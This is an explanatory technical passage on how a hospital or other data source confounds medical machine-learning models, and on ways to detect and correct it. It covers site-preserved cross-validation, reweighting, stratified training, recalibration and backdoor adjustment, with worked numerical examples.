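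The traces a hospital leaves on its slides can also distort image search, in which a pathologist looks for past cases that resemble a new one. In one set of 40 prostate cancer slides, 10 came from the University of Pittsburgh. A search for the five closest matches to each of those 10 gave 50 matches, 43 of which were also from Pittsburgh. About 12 would be expected by chance.

Pathology software now often relies on foundation models, large networks trained on huge numbers of unlabelled slides and then adapted to particular tasks. Despite all this training data, the models' features still reveal which hospital a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 small image patches from five cancers and five centres. A simple classifier fitted to the models' features identified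 the centre with 69% to 99% accuracy, depending on the model, and the cancer type with 49% to 83% accuracy.

They then examined the mistakes of their second classifier, which gave each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. When it got a breast or colon patch wrong, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. All five centres had supplied both cancers, so by chance about a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the patch. For the worst model, Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This is stronger evidence than the accuracy figures. Patches from the same slide could make a centre look easier to recognise than it is, but they cannot be misleading neighbours, because each slide has only one cancer type.

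### Keeping each hospital in one fold

In TCGA, the base rates of many traits differ between sites. Howard and colleagues found significant differences between sites in breast cancer patients' age, ancestry, hormone-receptor status, *TP53* mutations and three-year progression-free survival. Only two of the larger breast cancer sites had a majority of patients who got worse within three years. Cancer stage varied between sites in all six cancers studied.

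To measure how much this inflated reported accuracy, they compared two kinds of cross-validation. Both divide the patients into three parts, or folds, train on two and test on the third, then rotate until each fold has been tested. Standard cross-validation ignores the hospital, so patients from one site are usually in both the training and test folds. Preserved-site cross-validation puts all patients from a site in the same fold. It works like the leave-one-source-out test, which trains on all sources but one and tests on the one left out, except that it holds out a group of sites at a time.

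A random allocation of whole sites could put most of the positive cases in one fold, so the method searches for a balanced one:

1. Count the patients with each outcome at every site.
2. Assign each site to exactly one fold.
3. For each fold and outcome, take the number of patients, subtract the number that a perfectly even division would give, and square the result.
4. Add up the squares and choose the assignment with the smallest total.

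In symbols, with *k* folds, the quantity to minimise is:

error = Σ (patients with the outcome in the fold − all patients with the outcome / *k*)²

The sum covers every fold and every outcome. Suppose four hospitals have 100 patients each, with 40 sick at A, 5 at B, 30 at C and 15 at D. If they are split into two folds, each should contain 45 sick and 155 healthy patients. Putting A with B and C with D achieves this, so the error is 0. Putting A with C leaves 70 sick patients in one fold and 20 in the other, and the error is 2,500. With many sites, there are too many combinations to try by hand, so Howard and colleagues used quadratic programming, a standard technique for minimising sums of squares under constraints. This gave a perfect balance for 32 of 58 outcomes. Seven were noticeably uneven, all in colorectal cancer, which had fewer sites.

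Keeping sites whole lowered the AUC by an average of 0.069 across the 58 outcomes, and by as much as 0.291. Under standard cross-validation, networks had appeared to predict 56 of the outcomes better than chance. The AUC fell for 51 of those 56, and 20 were no longer detectable.

| What the network predicted | AUC, standard | AUC, sites kept whole |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
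| Ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Mucinous (mucus-producing) type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Features that pathologists can see under a microscope mostly remained predictable. Tumour grade in head and neck cancer was as predictable as before, and the two main types of breast cancer were nearly as easy to tell apart. Several common mutations also remained detectable. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the results for rare genetic changes are less reliable, because a handful of patients can raise or lower the score substantially.

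A network can also score lower at unfamiliar hospitals simply because it transfers poorly. Howard and colleagues looked for a more specific sign of source confounding in the breast cancer slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most patients had African ancestry. A network that had learned to associate Chicago's stain with African ancestry should wrongly predict African ancestry for European patients there. Networks trained under standard cross-validation made this mistake more often than networks that had never trained on Chicago's slides. But only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry, and the significance test counted 2,206 image tiles instead of patients, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

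Stain normalisation helped somewhat in these tests, although it did not hide the site. When each site's slides were kept together, 35.7% of outcomes became undetectable without any adjustment, compared with 17.5% with Macenko normalisation, a widely used method. Howard and colleagues still recommend normalising.

Preserved-site cross-validation corrects the estimate of performance without correcting the model. In the example with four hospitals, the best assignment puts A and B, whose base rates are 40% and 5%, in the same fold. A network trained on that fold can learn that A's patients are more likely to be sick, just as it could from an ordinary pool. This association does not raise its score on C and D, but it remains in the network. Dehkharghanian and colleagues make the same point about holding out institutions in TCGA. Developers also need accurate site names, because an institution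 listed under two names could end up in two folds.

Not every study yet tests its model on an institution held out of training. In *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides*, a study of brain tumours, slides from one institution formed a tight cluster that the model mostly rated low-risk. The institution's stain differed sharply from the others', and its patients were in both the training and test folds. The researchers name this as a possible confounder but did not test the model with that institution held out.

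### When a hospital supplies only one class

The 57 institutions with a single cancer type raise the question of what a network learns when one hospital's slides all have the same label. Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026), in *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, created this situation deliberately with two lung cancers from TCGA, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. (Text collections made up entirely of harmful or entirely of harmless examples have the same structure.)

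They first trained a network without any slides from one centre and measured its errors on that centre's images. Then they added the centre's slides of one cancer, trained again and tested on the same images. The slides from the other centres stayed the same and included both cancers. If a network had learned what the cancers look like, adding one centre's slides of one cancer should not make it worse at recognising the other.

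In the worked example, the centre was Asterand, a tissue supplier. When the training data contained no Asterand slides, the network misclassified 149 of 257 Asterand images of one cancer and 48 of 256 of the other. After Asterand slides of only the first cancer were added to the training data, errors on that cancer fell to 2, but errors on the other rose to 198. The network now labelled most Asterand images as the first cancer, the only label that Asterand's training slides had carried.

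Kheiri and colleagues summarise such results in a number they call the deceptive signal:

deceptive signal = change in error rate on the missing class − average change in error rate on the included classes

Here the first change is 0.77 − 0.19 = 0.58 and the second is 0.007 − 0.58 = −0.573, which gives a signal of about 1.15. The signal can range from −2 to 2, and zero means the two error rates changed by the same amount.

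They repeated the experiment with three network designs. For each design, they varied the pool from three to five centres and left out each cancer in turn, which made ten comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. The table shows the average of the ten comparisons for each design.

| Network | Errors with the centre left out | Errors on the included class | Errors on the missing class | Deceptive signal: average (range) |
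|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 34.5% | 8.6% | 61.5% | 0.53 (0.13 to 1.01) |
| ResNet | 38.3% | 11.7% | 62.4% | 0.51 (0.18 to 0.73) |
| DenseNet | 35.7% | 7.1% | 64.4% | 0.57 (0.25 to 0.88) |

The paper prints one ResNet signal as 1.15, but the error rates beside it give 0.37, the value used in the table. Kheiri and colleagues also write that the signal often exceeds 1.0, but only two of their 30 printed values do, and one of those is the doubtful 1.15.

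The three designs behaved almost identically, and errors on the missing class rose in all 30 comparisons. The size of the signal is harder to interpret. About half of it comes from improvement on the included class, and some of that improvement may be legitimate learning about how that cancer looks at that centre. The networks were also weak to begin with. In one comparison, EfficientNet misclassified 63% of one cancer's images before it had trained on any slides from the centre. Adding slides of only one cancer also raises that cancer's overall prevalence in training, the same complication as in Compton's balancing experiment. The test sets contained only images from the chosen centre, so the results don't show whether the errors were confined to that centre.

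Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, avoided this last problem by fixing the number of training slides and strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in steps. They used two hospitals at a time and measured the link with Cramér's V, which here equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient in the photoacoustic study. Hospital and diagnosis were always uncorrelated in the test slides. Accuracy fell as the training correlation rose, across six foundation models and four tasks, including tasks on breast and lung cancers from TCGA.

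The confounding affected some models much less than others. Averaged over correlations from 0 to 1, balanced accuracy on the TCGA breast slides was 88.8% for CONCH and 61.7% for KAIKO, with the same method of combining patches into a slide-level diagnosis. CONCH and KEEP, the other model that did well on these slides, were both trained on text as well as images, but two models are too few to show that the text helped. A model can also get a higher average simply by being better at the task. At a correlation of 1, every slide of one cancer comes from one hospital, so the labels don't determine whether a network should learn the difference between the cancers or the difference between the hospitals.

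### When the difference between hospitals is real

If hospitals treat different patients, their slides differ partly because of biology, and a method that removes every trace of the hospital may remove useful information. Breast tumours in African American women tend to be of higher grade and more often lack the three receptors that guide treatment, so a network could legitimately find some evidence of ancestry in the tissue. Howard and colleagues concede that their test could hide a true association if it occurred at only one site.

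They also ran a simulation to test which kind of difference networks detect more easily. Using only slides from Pittsburgh, they trained a network to pick out 23 target patients from a group of 69. They varied how many of the 23 had tumours without oestrogen receptors, a difference visible in the tissue, and how many had slides with colours shifted by up to 5%. The network detected the colour shift more easily than the receptor difference. When all 23 had the colour shift, the AUC was 1.00, and even the most effective normalisation reduced it only to 0.934. A slight difference in staining would therefore be enough to explain the results for real hospitals, but the simulation doesn't show how much those results also reflect biology.

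The objection is stronger against methods that alter the features themselves, such as ComBat. This technique from genetics estimates how each site's average and spread differ from the rest for every feature, then shifts and rescales the site's values to match. Suppose a feature equals 1 in sick patients and 0 in healthy ones, and 40% of patients are sick at one hospital and 5% at another. The feature's averages are 0.40 and 0.05, and they differ only because the disease rates differ. Subtracting each hospital's average gives healthy patients a value of −0.40 at the first hospital and −0.05 at the second, so the correction has created a difference between healthy patients at the two hospitals.

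*Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* (Murchan, Ó Broin and colleagues, 2024) reports more encouraging results. In TCGA colon cancer, ComBat cut the AUC for identifying the site from 0.960 to 0.506 with one set of features. Race and response to treatment became harder to predict, while microsatellite instability, a genetic trait that helps doctors choose a treatment, was as predictable as before (0.667 and 0.669). Murchan and colleagues conclude that the method preserved real signals from the tissue. But microsatellite instability was not significantly associated with site in their data, so removing site differences was unlikely to affect it. A harder test would use a trait that is both visible in the tissue and unevenly spread across hospitals. Race could equally have become harder to predict because ComBat removed a shortcut based on site or because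 it removed real biological signals.

Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat lowered their combined measure of accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 settings. Averaged over all 48, the measure fell by 0.63 percentage points. ComBat often helped on one collection of lymph-node slides but hurt in 11 of 12 settings on the TCGA breast slides.

Other ways of suppressing hospital cues seem to sacrifice less performance. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training made every foundation model tested less sensitive to the hospital, but slightly reduced how well the features separated TCGA's classes. Nguyen and Ho (2026), in *fmMAP*, made sites harder to identify and raised accuracy on tissue type above 96%. Zhang (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*,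 also removed hospital cues without hurting disease classification. However, tissue type is easy to predict, so success there is weak evidence that information about subtler traits would survive.

Howard's breast cancer results are better evidence against the objection. Oestrogen-receptor status varied significantly between sites, yet networks could still predict it at hospitals absent from training, with little loss of accuracy. When a trait visibly marks the tissue, a network can predict it without relying on cues to the hospital, even if the trait's base rate differs between hospitals.

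Survival is more difficult, because it depends partly on things a slide may not show. A model can use a hospital's stain as a proxy for its patients' average stage or the quality of their treatment. Developers could give the model the recorded stage, but Howard and colleagues warn that adjusting for stage, age and sex would still not account for the treatments available at each hospital. For traits such as ancestry, they suggest studying slides that a single laboratory has stained and scanned. The patients would still differ between hospitals, but the slides would have fewer differences unrelated to the patients.

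## Diagnosing the confound and removing it by stratification or reweighting

Stain normalisation left a slide's hospital easy to identify, so developers often work on the link between hospital and label instead. A causal graph with three variables shows where that link comes from. Its arrows run from cause to effect:

X ← Z → Y

X is the input, Y the label and Z the source. The arrow from Z to X covers everything a hospital does to its images, from the choice of scanner to the metal token in the corner. The arrow from Z to Y covers whatever makes the label more common at one source than another, which may be unrelated to illness. In *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) studied clinical notes from two collections. Drug abuse appeared in 41.1% of the notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of those from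 MIMIC-III, an intensive-care collection. They think the gap reflects how each site's notes were sampled more than how many patients used drugs.

In an X-ray, the disease (Y) also changes the image (X), which adds an arrow from Y to X. Doctors want a model to predict the disease from the shadow it causes. But X and Y are also connected through the hospital (Z), so a model can instead predict the disease just by identifying which hospital the patient attended.

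The formula that gave a 36.5% chance of disease to an image that was 90% likely to come from hospital A follows from this graph. Let W stand for the features of the input that the label does not affect, such as the token. By the law of total probability, summing over sources:

P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | Z, W) × P(Z | W)

For a patient whose hospital we already know, the token adds no information about the disease. So P(Y | Z, W) is just P(Y | Z), which gives the earlier formula:

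P(Y | W) = Σ P(Y | Z) × P(Z | W)

P(Z | W) is the model's estimated probability of each source, and P(Y | Z) is the base rate at that source. Evidence about the patient then updates the resulting probability. A shadow triples the odds, which raises the probability from 36.5% to 63%.

The simplification fails if W helps predict the label within a single source. At Mount Sinai, inverted colours marked the emergency department's scans, and pneumonia was less common in those than in scans from the wards. Developers can restore the formula by treating each department as a separate source.

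### Which kind of independence to require

A model without this fault would give a patient the same score at either hospital. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this idea into a definition. Write X(z) for the input that an example would have had if it had come from source z, with everything else about it unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to the source if, for every pair of sources z and z′:

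f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Developers don't have X-rays of the same patients taken at the same moment in two hospitals, so they cannot directly check whether a model's predictions would change with the hospital. But Veitch and colleagues proved that if a model is invariant in this sense, its predictions on ordinary data must show a particular pattern, which depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

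Disease causes the shadow on an X-ray. A model that scores patients only by the shadow gives a high score to 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy at both hospitals. Its score is therefore independent of the source given the label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. The score still depends on the source when the label is ignored, because 36% of A's patients have the shadow and so get a high score, compared with 22% of B's. A developer who forced those two rates of high scores to match would penalise the model for a difference that arises because A has more sick people.

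When people assign a label by reading the text, as when they vote on whether a product review is helpful, the text causes the label. Suppose two shops each have equal numbers of well-written and badly written reviews. Readers at shop 1 vote 80% of the well-written reviews and 40% of the badly written ones helpful, while at shop 2 the figures are 60% and 20%. The base rates are then 60% at shop 1 and 40% at shop 2. Since the writing is equally good at both shops, the gap must come from the readers. With labels of this kind, a difference in base rates can therefore be hard to separate from a difference in labelling standards.

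A model that scores only the writing gives high scores to half the reviews at each shop, so its score is independent of the source across all reviews. Among the reviews that readers voted helpful, however, 67% are well written at shop 1 and 75% at shop 2, so the score depends on the source within that group.

| Share of examples with a high score | All examples | Positive label only |
|---|---|---|
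| X-rays scored by the shadow, hospitals A and B | 36% and 22% | 60% and 60% |
| Reviews scored by the writing, shops 1 and 2 | 50% and 50% | 67% and 75% |

Neither model uses the source, yet each would fail the test that suits the other. The choice of test also matters in training, because developers often add a penalty that pushes the model towards one of these patterns, and Veitch and colleagues found that a penalty based on the wrong causal story can make the model worse. The rule for reviews also assumes that the selection of examples did not depend on both source and label. If it did, independence given the label can be the right condition even when the text causes the label.

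A model can pass the right test without being invariant, because it could raise scores for some of a hospital's patients and lower them for others without changing the overall distribution.

### Checks on the data and the model

Developers can first run three checks on the data to see whether recognising the source could raise a model's score, then three on the trained model to see whether it did.

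The easiest check is to tabulate the labels by source. Counts are more useful than percentages, because a source with very few positives will cause trouble later even if its percentage looks reasonable. In the drug-abuse notes, one source has 1,040 positives among 2,528 notes and the other has 371 among 1,877.

The table is enough to score a predictor that uses only the source and ranks every example by its source's base rate. The formula used for hospitals A and B gives this predictor an AUC of 0.62 on the drug-abuse notes, compared with 0.75 on A and B and 0.86 on the two hospital systems that Zech and colleagues pooled. With many small sources, it is safer to take the base rates from the training data and score the predictor on other examples, because a hospital with three patients can easily have a rate of 0% or 100% by chance.

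The next step is to train a classifier to predict the source from the input, using examples with only one label at a time. If the labels are mixed, the classifier can predict the source partly from signs of the disease. A classifier that used only the shadow would identify the correct hospital for 57% of patients at A and B, because the shadow is more common at A. Among healthy patients, it would do no better than chance.

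Once there is a trained model, developers can compare its AUC on the pooled test set with its AUC inside each source. Meisner, Parikh and Kerr (2019), in *Developing Biomarker Combinations in Multicenter Studies via Direct Maximization and Penalization*, summarise the second kind in one number, the centre-adjusted AUC:

adjusted AUC = Σ (share of all positive cases that come from the centre) × (AUC within the centre)

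The model that used both the shadow and the look of the hospital had a pooled AUC of 0.83 but an adjusted AUC of 0.70. Adjustment lowered the AUC of Zech's pooled network from 0.931 to about 0.80. Some of the AUC that Zech's network lost may have been legitimate, because Mount Sinai's patients were probably sicker.

Holding out a whole source is the fifth check. *Ten quick tips for ensuring machine learning model validity* recommends testing on new batches rather than merging batches and splitting them at random. *Tumour-educated platelets for breast cancer detection* shows how much difference this can make. Its researchers built two classifiers to detect breast cancer from genetic material in blood platelets. They found a hospital effect that they could not correct without losing performance, then tested the classifiers on 37 patients and 36 healthy women from a new single-centre study.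 The AUCs were 0.55 and 0.54. Unequal cancer rates at the training hospitals are only one possible cause of this poor performance. With enough sources, preserved-site cross-validation repeats the test across all of them.

As a last check, to isolate the cause, the developer builds test sets from the same sources, varying only how the positives are divided between them. Swapping the base rates of A and B, which cut the AUC from 0.83 to 0.33, was one such test. Blurry scanners or stricter radiologists cannot explain the drop, because the images and labels come from the same two hospitals as before.

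Ding and colleagues developed a systematic way to do this. They trained on 2,000 notes, with drug abuse in 50% of the Washington notes and 20% of those from the other source. They then drew test sets of 500 notes, varying the ratio between the two rates while keeping the overall share of positives and the share of notes from each source the same as in training. Different mixes of the two sources gave 1,287 workable settings. Varying the ratio in both directions is useful because backdoor adjustment, which averages a model's predictions over the possible sources, made their classifier steadier when the positives shifted towards one source and slightly worse when they shifted towards the other.

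### Reweighting the two hospitals

If the checks find a problem, the most direct remedy is to make label and source independent in the training data. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, derive the weight that each example needs:

weight = P(y) × P(z) / P(y, z) = P(y) / P(y | z)

Reweighting gives each example a weight equal to its label's frequency in the whole pool divided by that label's frequency at the example's source. In the pool of 2,000 patients from A and B, 22.5% are sick.

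| Group | Patients | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick at A | 400 | 0.225 / 0.40 = 0.56 | 225 |
| Healthy at A | 600 | 0.775 / 0.60 = 1.29 | 775 |
| Sick at B | 50 | 0.225 / 0.05 = 4.5 | 225 |
| Healthy at B | 950 | 0.775 / 0.95 = 0.82 | 775 |

Each hospital now counts as 1,000 patients with a disease rate of 22.5%. During training, the developer multiplies each patient's loss by that patient's weight, so a mistake on a sick patient from B adds eight times as much to the total loss as the same mistake on a sick patient from A. A predictor that uses only the hospital now has an AUC of exactly 0.5. The shadow appears in 29% of the weighted patients at each hospital, so a score based on it is now independent of the hospital, both overall and given the label.

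Makar and colleagues prove that the best possible predictor on data balanced this way ignores the source. They assume that the label affects the input only through some feature that the source does not alter, and that the model can recover this feature from the input. The shadow meets both conditions because it looks the same at both hospitals.

The cost is a noisier model. Half the weight for "sick" now rests on 50 people from B, and if a few of them are unusual, the model will learn from their quirks. A standard formula gives the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information:

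effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective number of sick patients is 450² / (400 × 0.5625² + 50 × 4.5²), or about 178, so reweighting in effect discards 60% of the 450. The healthy patients' weights are much more even, so their effective number falls only from 1,550 to 1,471.

Makar and colleagues reduce the noise by adding a penalty when the model's internal features are distributed differently across sources. They apply it to the weighted data, where a good feature should have the same distribution at every source. The same penalty would bias the model if applied to the original data, because sick patients are more common at A.

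### Discarding patients, or comparing them only within a hospital

Developers can also equalise the base rates by discarding patients. As the table shows, the cost depends on which patients they discard.

| Method | Sick | Healthy | Disease rate at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 450 | 1,550 | 40% and 5% |
| Reweighting (effective numbers) | 178 | 1,471 | 22.5% at both |
| Discard healthy patients from B | 450 | 675 | 40% at both |
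| Discard until all four groups have 50 | 100 | 100 | 50% at both |

Discarding 875 healthy patients from B keeps every sick patient. Compton and colleagues used this approach with X-rays. It avoids the loss from reweighting because it does not make the two hospitals count equally. B now supplies only a ninth of the data, so if its patients differ from A's in ways that matter, the training data will contain few examples of those differences. The model's predictions will also reflect a 40% rate of sickness wherever it is used. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest gives the hospitals equal influence but leaves only a tenth of the patients.

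In theory, reweighting should usually work better than discarding data, because it uses all the data. But a large neural network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and once the loss is close to zero, multiplying it by a weight of 4.5 changes little. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) mention this weakness in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Discarding data also held up well in the text benchmarks run by Tan and colleagues.

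Stratified training does not change the base rates and compares patients only with others from the same source. Meisner and colleagues do this by choosing the combination of blood and urine measurements that directly maximises the centre-adjusted AUC. They developed the method for a study of kidney injury in 1,219 heart-surgery patients at six centres. The pool from A and B contains 697,500 possible pairs of a sick patient and a healthy one. Stratified training uses the 287,500 pairs within a hospital and drops the other 410,000, including every pair that a model could rank correctly by recognising hospital A.

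The method doesn't reward a model for learning the hospital's identity, but it doesn't penalise the model for it either. Adding ten points to the score of every patient at hospital A changes no comparison within A, so a model that started with such an offset could keep it. The scores also only rank patients, so someone has to convert them into probabilities afterwards. Meisner and colleagues offer an optional penalty on differences between the centres' AUCs. With it, a developer might choose a model with an adjusted AUC of 0.68 and centre AUCs between 0.64 and 0.72 over one with an adjusted AUC of 0.70 and centre AUCs between 0.55 and 0.85.

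### When equal base rates are not enough

Balancing works well when the source affects the input in a simple way. Schrouff and colleagues tested how far this holds by training networks to classify handwritten digits as small or large. A band of red or blue noise across the top of each image represented the source. They then evaluated each network on images in which the colour was unrelated to the digit.

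| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the digit | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Balanced, but a green cross was also linked to the digit | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Balanced, but the colour depended on both source and digit | 0.672 | 0.000 |

In the second row, the researchers could no longer read the colour from the network's internal features. In the third, the network had a second shortcut that balancing by source did not remove. A scanner brand that both hospitals use, but mostly for sicker patients, would have the same effect. In the last row, the image was one colour if the digit was large or came from the second source, and the other colour otherwise. The colour therefore still gave information about the digit even after source and digit were independent. A hospital could create this problem by reserving its portable scanner for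 its sickest patients.

In the last case, adding a penalty to make the score independent of source given the label greatly improved performance on the worst group. In the green cross case, the same penalty reduced worst-group performance to chance, probably because the network came to rely on the cross alone. A developer who knows only that balancing has failed cannot tell which of the two cases applies.

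When the text causes the label, balancing can also create a difference in text quality between sources. At each of the two shops, half the reviews were well written. After reweighting by the same formula, the share is 46% at shop 1 and 54% at shop 2. If the developer then adds the penalty that suits this causal structure, which makes the score unconditionally independent of the shop, it will discourage the model from using writing quality.

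Schrouff and colleagues found this conflict in real Amazon reviews, where they had marked the source by altering common words ("the" became "thexxxx" or "theyyyy"). Balancing alone kept accuracy stable, at 0.574 on data like the training set and 0.583 on data where source and vote were no longer linked. Without balancing, accuracy fell from 0.658 to 0.558. Adding a moderate penalty when training on the balanced data made accuracy less stable again. The penalty worked better on the unbalanced data, and they recommend using it that way for tasks of this kind.

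### Sources with only one label

All of these corrections need overlap, meaning that each label occurs at each source. If hospital B had sent 1,000 healthy patients and no sick ones, calculating the weight for its sick patients would require dividing by zero, and there would be no patients to apply it to. Matching B's base rate by discarding patients would remove every sick patient at A. Stratified training would have no pairs of sick and healthy patients to compare at B, so B's data would contribute nothing. The developer could still train on A alone, but adding B's healthy patients would bring the confound back.

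The overall totals may not show that the data are close to this limit. If B had sent one sick patient among its 1,000, that patient would get a weight of about 200, and the effective number of sick patients in the whole pool would be 4. Tan and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse with more categories, because the rarest category limits how much data a balanced set can keep.

If hospital A had only sick patients and hospital B only healthy ones, even the independence tests would stop working. Each label would come from only one source, so any score would be independent of source given the label, including one that only identified the hospital. Requiring the score to be independent of source without conditioning on the label would prevent the model from predicting the label.

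In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) took real measurements of gene activity, assigned the samples at random to two groups, and simulated processing them in two laboratory batches. No gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could beat a 50% error rate on new samples. When each batch contained equal numbers from both groups, cross-validation estimated the error roughly correctly. As the groups became more concentrated in separate batches, the estimated error fell further below 50%, reaching 0% when each batch contained only one group.

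Correcting the measurements helped only when some genes truly differed between the groups and the confounding was mild. Soneson and colleagues applied ComBat, which aligns each site's averages and spreads, and set it to preserve differences between the groups. With partial confounding, it also preserved some of the batch difference, and cross-validation still underestimated the error. With complete confounding, they could not use that setting because group and batch were identical. ComBat then removed every average difference between the groups, real or not, and cross-validation often gave error estimates well above 50%.

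A source may also contain both labels and still lack the overlap that reweighting needs. If all of B's sick patients have mild disease, no weighting can supply examples of severe cases from B's scanner.

### The case for keeping the source

Balancing can make predictions worse even when it works perfectly. When the shadow is present, a balanced model gives a 47% chance of disease at both hospitals, because its implied base rate is 22.5%. The true figures are 67% at A and 14% at B. If the model will be used only at A and B, and their base rates don't change, using the source is optimal, because removing it makes the predictions wrong at both hospitals and cuts the pooled AUC from 0.83 to 0.70.

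How stable the base rates must be depends on the task, but we can work it out for A and B. Suppose the overall disease rate stays at 22.5% while the gap between the hospitals shrinks from its original 35 percentage points. The model that uses the hospital has the better pooled AUC until the gap falls to about 14 points, with roughly 30% of patients sick at A and 15% at B. Below that, the shadow alone ranks patients better. So the source can be worth keeping through moderate changes in the base rates, but using it would make the ranking worse if a referral clinic became a screening centre.

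A hospital may refuse a model that misses every sick patient at B, however well it ranks patients. The model with correct probabilities but zero worst-group accuracy missed all the sick patients at B. Rules on equal treatment can also forbid using a source that is a proxy for patients' race or income.

Supplying the hospital's name as an input, instead of letting the network infer it from the image, lets the developer see which base rate the model is using and replace it when it goes out of date. The network can still infer the hospital from the pixels, so the checks above remain necessary.

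### Recalibrating for a new hospital

When a model moves to a hospital with a different base rate, its probabilities need correcting even if it ignores the source. The balanced model would predict about 201 cases among 1,000 patients at the third hospital, where 50 are sick. That is better than the 342 predicted by the model that mistook the new hospital for A, but still four times too many. If the disease looks the same at the new hospital, the developer can divide out the old base rate and multiply in the new one:

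new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds) / (old base-rate odds)

For a patient with the shadow, the old odds are 67.5 to 77.5. Replacing the base rate of 22.5% with one of 5% changes the odds to 15 to 95, a probability of 14%. For a patient without the shadow, the probability falls from 13% to just under 3%. The expected total falls to 50.

This correction never changes the order of the patients, so it cannot repair a model whose ranking depends on the source. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, get round this by training a model to predict the label and the source together. They then adjust each combination separately:

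new P(y, z | x) ∝ old P(y, z | x) × new P(y, z) / old P(y, z)

Summing the results over sources gives the probability of disease. At a new hospital where half the images resemble A's and half resemble B's, but disease is equally common in both halves, the unadjusted model had an AUC of 0.60. After this adjustment, whether an image resembles A's or B's no longer affects the prediction, and the AUC returns to 0.70.

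Sun and colleagues use the EM algorithm to estimate the new base rates from unlabelled patients. The algorithm predicts every patient's label and source using the current base rates, replaces those rates with the average of the predictions, and repeats. At the third hospital, where every image resembles A's, the estimate would start at A's rate of 40%, move to 34% and then 29%, and eventually settle at 5%. It would settle there because 22% of the patients have the shadow, and if 60% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have it, 5% is the only disease rate that fits.

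Sun and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using the patient's sex in place of the hospital. They trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on data in which sex and disease were strongly correlated, then varied the correlation across 21 test sets. The ordinary model got worse as the correlation moved away from the one in training, while models designed to ignore sex performed about equally well throughout. The adjusted model beat both over most of the range. When the correlation was zero, sex carried no information, and the adjusted model did no better than the models that ignored it. On a collection of online comments, the method's average accuracy was 85%, compared with 88% for an ordinary model. The most common combination of label and group made up an even larger share of that test set than of the training data, which favoured a model that had specialised in it.

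The method requires well-calibrated probabilities and source labels for at least some of the training data. It also depends heavily on the disease looking the same at every hospital. If the shadow appeared in 24% of healthy patients at the third hospital instead of 20%, perhaps because of a blurrier scanner, the estimated disease rate would be 14.5%, nearly three times the true rate. Labelling a few hundred of that hospital's patients would be enough to reveal an error that large.

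## Clinical notes and hate speech from different institutions and datasets

Written text can reveal its source as clearly as a scanner's marks do. One hospital's doctors may use an acronym that nobody else uses, or its software may insert the same headings into every note. Different types of notes also cover different subjects, so a palliative care specialist and an emergency doctor write about different things even in the same building. Tan and colleagues found that a language model's internal features differed between sources, and training methods designed to remove those differences did not easily do so.

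Base rates in text collections often differ because researchers sought out positive examples. In an example from Tan and colleagues, a team wants to detect goals-of-care conversations, in which seriously ill patients tell staff what they want from treatment. The team collects notes from palliative care specialists, who have many such conversations, and adds a random sample of notes from emergency admissions. A model trained on these notes learns to predict a conversation whenever a note reads like a specialist's. Later the palliative service starts screening patients at random, and the other site opens a wing for intensive care planning. The model now predicts too many conversations in the palliative notes and too few in the others. The two errors could cancel out, so the total might look right.

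The drug-abuse notes that Ding and colleagues studied have a similar history. They come from the Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC), which combines notes on chronic pain patients at the University of Washington with discharge notes for intensive care patients in MIMIC-III. To find more notes that mentioned problems such as drug use, unemployment and homelessness, the corpus's creators chose 71% of the training notes by active learning, in which a program picks the examples that people will label. Four medical students labelled the corpus, so different labelling standards probably explain little of the gap between the two sources' rates of drug abuse.

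### Backdoor adjustment

Landeiro and Culotta (2016), in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, proposed a correction for text that leaves the training data as they are. They named it backdoor adjustment, after a formula from causal inference:

P(label | text) = Σ P(label | text, source) × P(source)

The developer needs to know the source of each training example, but not the source of the texts that the model will later classify. The procedure has five steps:

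1. Add the source to each training example as an extra input.
2. Train the model to predict the label from the text and the source together.
3. Record what share of the training examples came from each source.
4. For a new text, make one prediction for each possible source, as if the text had come from there.
5. Average these predictions, using the shares from step 3 as weights.

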